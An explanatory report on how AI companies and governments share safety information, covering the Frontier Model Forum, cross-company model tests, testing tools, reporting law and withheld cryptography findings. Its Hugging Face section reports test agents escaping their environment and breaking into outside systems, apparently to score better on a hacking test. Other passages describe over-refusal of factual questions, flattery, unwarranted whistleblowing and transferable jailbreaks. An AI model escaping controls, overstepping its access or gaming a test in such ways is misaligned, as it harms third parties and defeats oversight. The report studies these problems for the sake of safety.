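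- The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025 and in force since February 2026, combines a ban with exceptions for public authorities. The EU needs such exceptions if it is to use its powers under the AI Act on foreign companies.

None of these clauses would prevent a government from asking for documents, error rates or permission to test a system. Their effect on model weights is less certain. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". That definition fits a program well, but weights are numbers produced by training, which are not source code in the ordinary sense and not obviously a sequence of steps. A regulator that wanted to examine a foreign model's weights could argue that the ban does not apply to them.

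## Sharing safety information and code between AI companies

Companies that resist giving their code to governments have even more reason to keep it from competitors. Yet in March 2025 six large AI developers announced an agreement to warn each other about dangerous flaws and abilities in their models, and that summer two of them tested each other's models. As far as outsiders know, these companies exchange findings, threat reports and test methods, but not source code or model weights.

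### Why rivals share and why they hold back

A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed strings of text that broke the safeguards of open models. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen.

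If only one company hears about such a weakness, its competitors' customers stay exposed, and that company may take all the blame. In June 2026 the US government ordered that access to Anthropic's latest models be halted. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 security experts signed a protest letter arguing that the problem Amazon's researchers had flagged also existed in other leading models.

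Sharing also saves work. Suppose a team of biologists and engineers needs three months to write a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If six companies each write their own, they use 18 team-months and get results that nobody can compare. One shared test would take three team-months, although any gap in it would affect all six companies.

Companies limit what they share partly because a rival can learn something valuable from a safety report, even if only that a new ability is possible. A warning can also become evidence in a lawsuit, and each extra copy of a working attack makes theft more likely.

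Antitrust law also makes companies cautious about sharing because it restricts agreements between competitors. Exchanging jailbreaks is unlikely to violate it, but an agreement to delay risky models could look like a plan to limit competition. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. That statement may not cover a company telling its rivals what its next model can do.

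### How airlines pool safety data

Airlines have dealt with similar worries through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry started in 2007. Airlines contribute flight data and voluntary staff reports. The nonprofit MITRE hosts the information and removes details that would identify an airline or a pilot. An airline can compare itself with the industry but cannot look up a named competitor. Participants agree to use the data for safety, not punishment.

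Pooling data can expose a pattern that a single company might miss. For example, if one landing in 1,000 at an airport sets off a terrain warning, an airline with 1,000 landings a year there will see about one warning a year and may attribute it to chance. Ten such airlines that pool their data will see about ten in the same place. In a real case, pooled data drew attention to terrain warnings in northern California, and the FAA changed how it directed aircraft there.

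More than 40 airlines take part in ASIAS, and they operate about 99% of US airline flights. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish. A joint government and industry safety team that uses the data reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS existed for only the last part of that period. Confidentiality also has a drawback, because the US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2013 that the FAA's own safety inspectors had only limited access to the system.

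AI companies could copy the neutral host and the ban on punishment more easily than the anonymity. With six participants, readers may immediately recognize the source of a report that describes an unusual ability or safeguard. Airlines also fly many of the same aircraft on the same routes, whereas an AI company's report may concern a model that its rivals have never used.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

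Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names aviation and nuclear energy as industries to learn from and lists six companies in the 2025 agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Participation is voluntary, and the agreement covers three kinds of information:

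- **Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats**, such as evidence about people trying to break into or manipulate a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company could use a rival's jailbreak report to improve its own filters or write a new test, but not to make its chatbot more popular. This rule is hard to enforce because engineers who learn how a competitor's model works cannot forget it when they return to product development.

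The Frontier Model Forum first tried sharing information with material that members were already publishing. It notified researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By February 2026, members had also exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve legitimate or dangerous work in biology and computer security.

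The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it has not given examples or the number of reports. The claim is plausible, though the Forum is assessing its own scheme. Anthropic's dashboard of software flaws is much more useful to outsiders because it shows how many reports led to a known patch. The Forum could publish similar totals without naming a company or a flaw. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* also points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see whether or how the companies enforce it.

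None of the Forum's published lists includes model weights or the source code used to train or run a model. The closest items are attack prompts and test data. Recipients need little beyond these, because a company can try a rival's jailbreak on its own model without seeing the rival's code. Companies sometimes go further and let competitors use a model, which is very different from giving them a copy of its weights. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Google and Microsoft, could use Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing, the company's cyber defence programme.

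Companies can act on each other's warnings more easily if they all describe flaws in the same way. In November the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one the software industry uses for vulnerabilities. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale considers how much ability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. A company that receives 50 reports in a week could then address an easy trick that unlocks help with many kinds of attack before one that takes an expert a day to get a single answer.

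### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they used publicly available models and published the results on 27 August. They ran the tests through the programming interfaces that customers use, so neither received the other's weights. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters that would have blocked the test questions. The results therefore describe the models more than the protected products that customers used.

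OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The main findings were mixed:

| Subject | Who tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini generally resisted better than the Claude models |
| Factual questions | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's answered more and made more mistakes |
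| Help with harmful tasks | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than the Claude models or o3 |
| Flattery | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble |

The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models. A company has little commercial reason to publish such a result, so it is more credible than a comparison favouring Anthropic's models would have been.

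The exercise did not rank the models, and the companies did not intend it to. Each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them. For some tests, which result is better also depends on what a user needs. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 hard questions and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 40 wrong. The second gives 50 correct answers to the first model's 20 but four times as many wrong ones, so a student might prefer the second model and a pharmacist the first.

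The tests were also less useful because the results appeared almost three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, too late to help with its launch. Testing unreleased models would give earlier warnings, but it would also let a competitor see them before launch. Even access to public models depended on goodwill. That August, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking the terms of service and cut off its general access to Claude, but said safety testing could continue.

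### Test programs that anyone can use

Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing the programs they use for testing. In May 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. An Inspect test combines a set of questions, instructions for running the model and a method for scoring its answers. Whoever found that the chatbot gave dangerous advice about a medicine in 12 of 200 attempts could share all three parts. Another company could then run the same 200 attempts on its own model and get a comparable figure without revealing anything about how its model works.

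Anthropic released a more automated tool, Petri, in October 2025, after using similar methods to test OpenAI's models. A researcher describes a situation, such as an employee discovering fraud, in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the other people and simulates software tools, while the model under test decides what to do. A third model reads the conversation and scores it for problems such as deception or flattery.

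In its first trial, Anthropic used 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report a company for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A fixed list of questions might never reveal such odd behaviour. But the scores depend on the judgment of another AI model, so people still have to read a sample of the conversations.

A developer that publishes a test program reveals very few of its secrets, because the program contains neither the weights nor the training methods of its commercial model. The test questions are more sensitive. Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models may then score well without becoming safer. An attacker could also learn something from a detailed question about weapons. A sensible approach is to publish the program and a few examples, and to exchange the dangerous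 or easily memorised questions through a confidential channel such as the Forum's.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Its agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

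Each company at first had only half of the story:

| Date | What the companies knew or disclosed |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not know which model had powered it. OpenAI asked whether the break-in affected OpenAI. |
| 19 July | OpenAI found an attack on its own systems and linked it to its hacking tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. |
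| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports. |

The first entry draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the account of OpenAI's discovery comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If OpenAI's timeline is accurate, the five-day gap between the two announcements was mostly due to a failure to connect information, not a decision to hide it. A legal duty to report the link as soon as it was discovered would have shortened the gap by about a day.

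A private channel between Hugging Face and the AI developers might have helped more. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack. If it had sent a few identifying details to the main AI companies when it found the intrusion, OpenAI could have searched its own records for a match. But the Forum's agreement covered only its members, which did not include Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also had trouble using commercial AI models to analyse the attack. Their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Developers could prepare for similar cases by agreeing in advance how a victim can prove its identity and get access to their models.

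Failing to share earlier warnings was probably the bigger missed opportunity. Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the break-in, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. An airline would tell other airlines about a near miss. If AI companies had told each other about agents that tried to leave their test environments, each could have checked its own defences before July. The Forum does not publish what its members exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them shared such warnings.

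Most of the details reached the public slowly and at OpenAI's discretion. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI contributed to a 23-page account that Hugging Face published a few days later. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out five weeks after the company's first announcement and identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. Those organisations needed a private warning much sooner than the public needed a full account.

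OpenAI also let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, so their report is less useful for judging how quickly OpenAI warned others. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

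### Whether the law should require more sharing

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, although only California's law was in force. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, of at least bodily injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

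- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- The incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. They also see a practical problem with all such conditions: a company may need a full investigation to learn whether it must report, even though the report is meant to reveal the facts.

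They would extend the duty to unexpected events that reveal a dangerous ability or a security failure, even if nobody is hurt and the model is unreleased. A company could send a short notice first and a full report after dealing with the emergency. Officials could then demand missing details, such as how difficult the escape was, what instructions the agents had and how quickly the developer warned those affected. Governments would pass the information to federal agencies, allies and companies at risk, and to the public where appropriate. Confidentiality rules and anonymous, combined reports would reduce the burden on developers.

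The Forum warns against broad reporting duties. It argues that officials who receive too many reports may miss the serious ones, and that companies will tell each other less if discussing a near miss can trigger a report to a regulator. The Forum has an interest in narrow rules because its members would have to write the reports, but its second argument has some support from aviation, where airlines share more freely because the data-sharing program ASIAS is separate from enforcement.

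The two positions can be combined. Developers should have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because an outsider has already been harmed. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, the developer could share a report through a protected exchange, with a promise that regulators will not use it as grounds for a penalty. The hardest cases would be those in between, such as an escape that the developer stops before it affects anyone.

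Companies outside the Forum have proposed their own exchange. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The Alliance has more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Wide membership would include more potential victims but make secrets harder to keep. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report, as in the PHP example, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 70% with 120. A large exchange is therefore better suited to sharing protective advice than working attacks.

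### Dangerous abilities and the cryptography findings

Companies may need to warn others about a model's abilities as well as its flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting abilities that could help both attackers and defenders. A developer or outside researcher would report such an ability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that could prepare for these abilities, before the public learned of them. In one example, a developer finds before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government helps use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

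Such a coordinator needs to know which reports to expect. Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues often complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead companies to report too much or too little. By June 2026 the US government was setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but a software flaw is much easier to define than a dangerous capability.

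In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

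The decision contrasts with one in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication helped researchers without exposing anyone. The December weaknesses are in mathematics that people already rely on. A patch can't fix them, so organisations have to replace the whole method, which is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish their own replacements until the first half of 2027.

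The public can act on this warning without the details, because the replacement already exists. But a vague warning also causes confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up, other official statements played down the danger, cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. Anthropic had also just published an unrelated, impractical attack on some post-quantum methods, which made it harder to tell the findings apart.

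In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) accepts the need for secrecy about attacks on systems in use, at least while people assess and repair them, but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest, but the argument does not depend on it. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, though perhaps not the same ones, which suggests that a third could too.

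The NSA disputed press reports that it had asked the companies to pause this research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement announced no pause and cited Goldwasser's argument, so they mostly agree with Goldwasser, the best-known critic of slowing the research. They differ more over who should examine the findings. Goldwasser stresses independent review and wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to work together, while the companies' statement mentions no reviewers outside the government. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, which gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than defenders would like.

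A small group of outside cryptographers could review the work confidentially. The companies could also publish a hash of each finding, as Anthropic already does for software flaws, and have an independent archive record the date. The companies are currently withholding the exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot check their statement that they told the government promptly.
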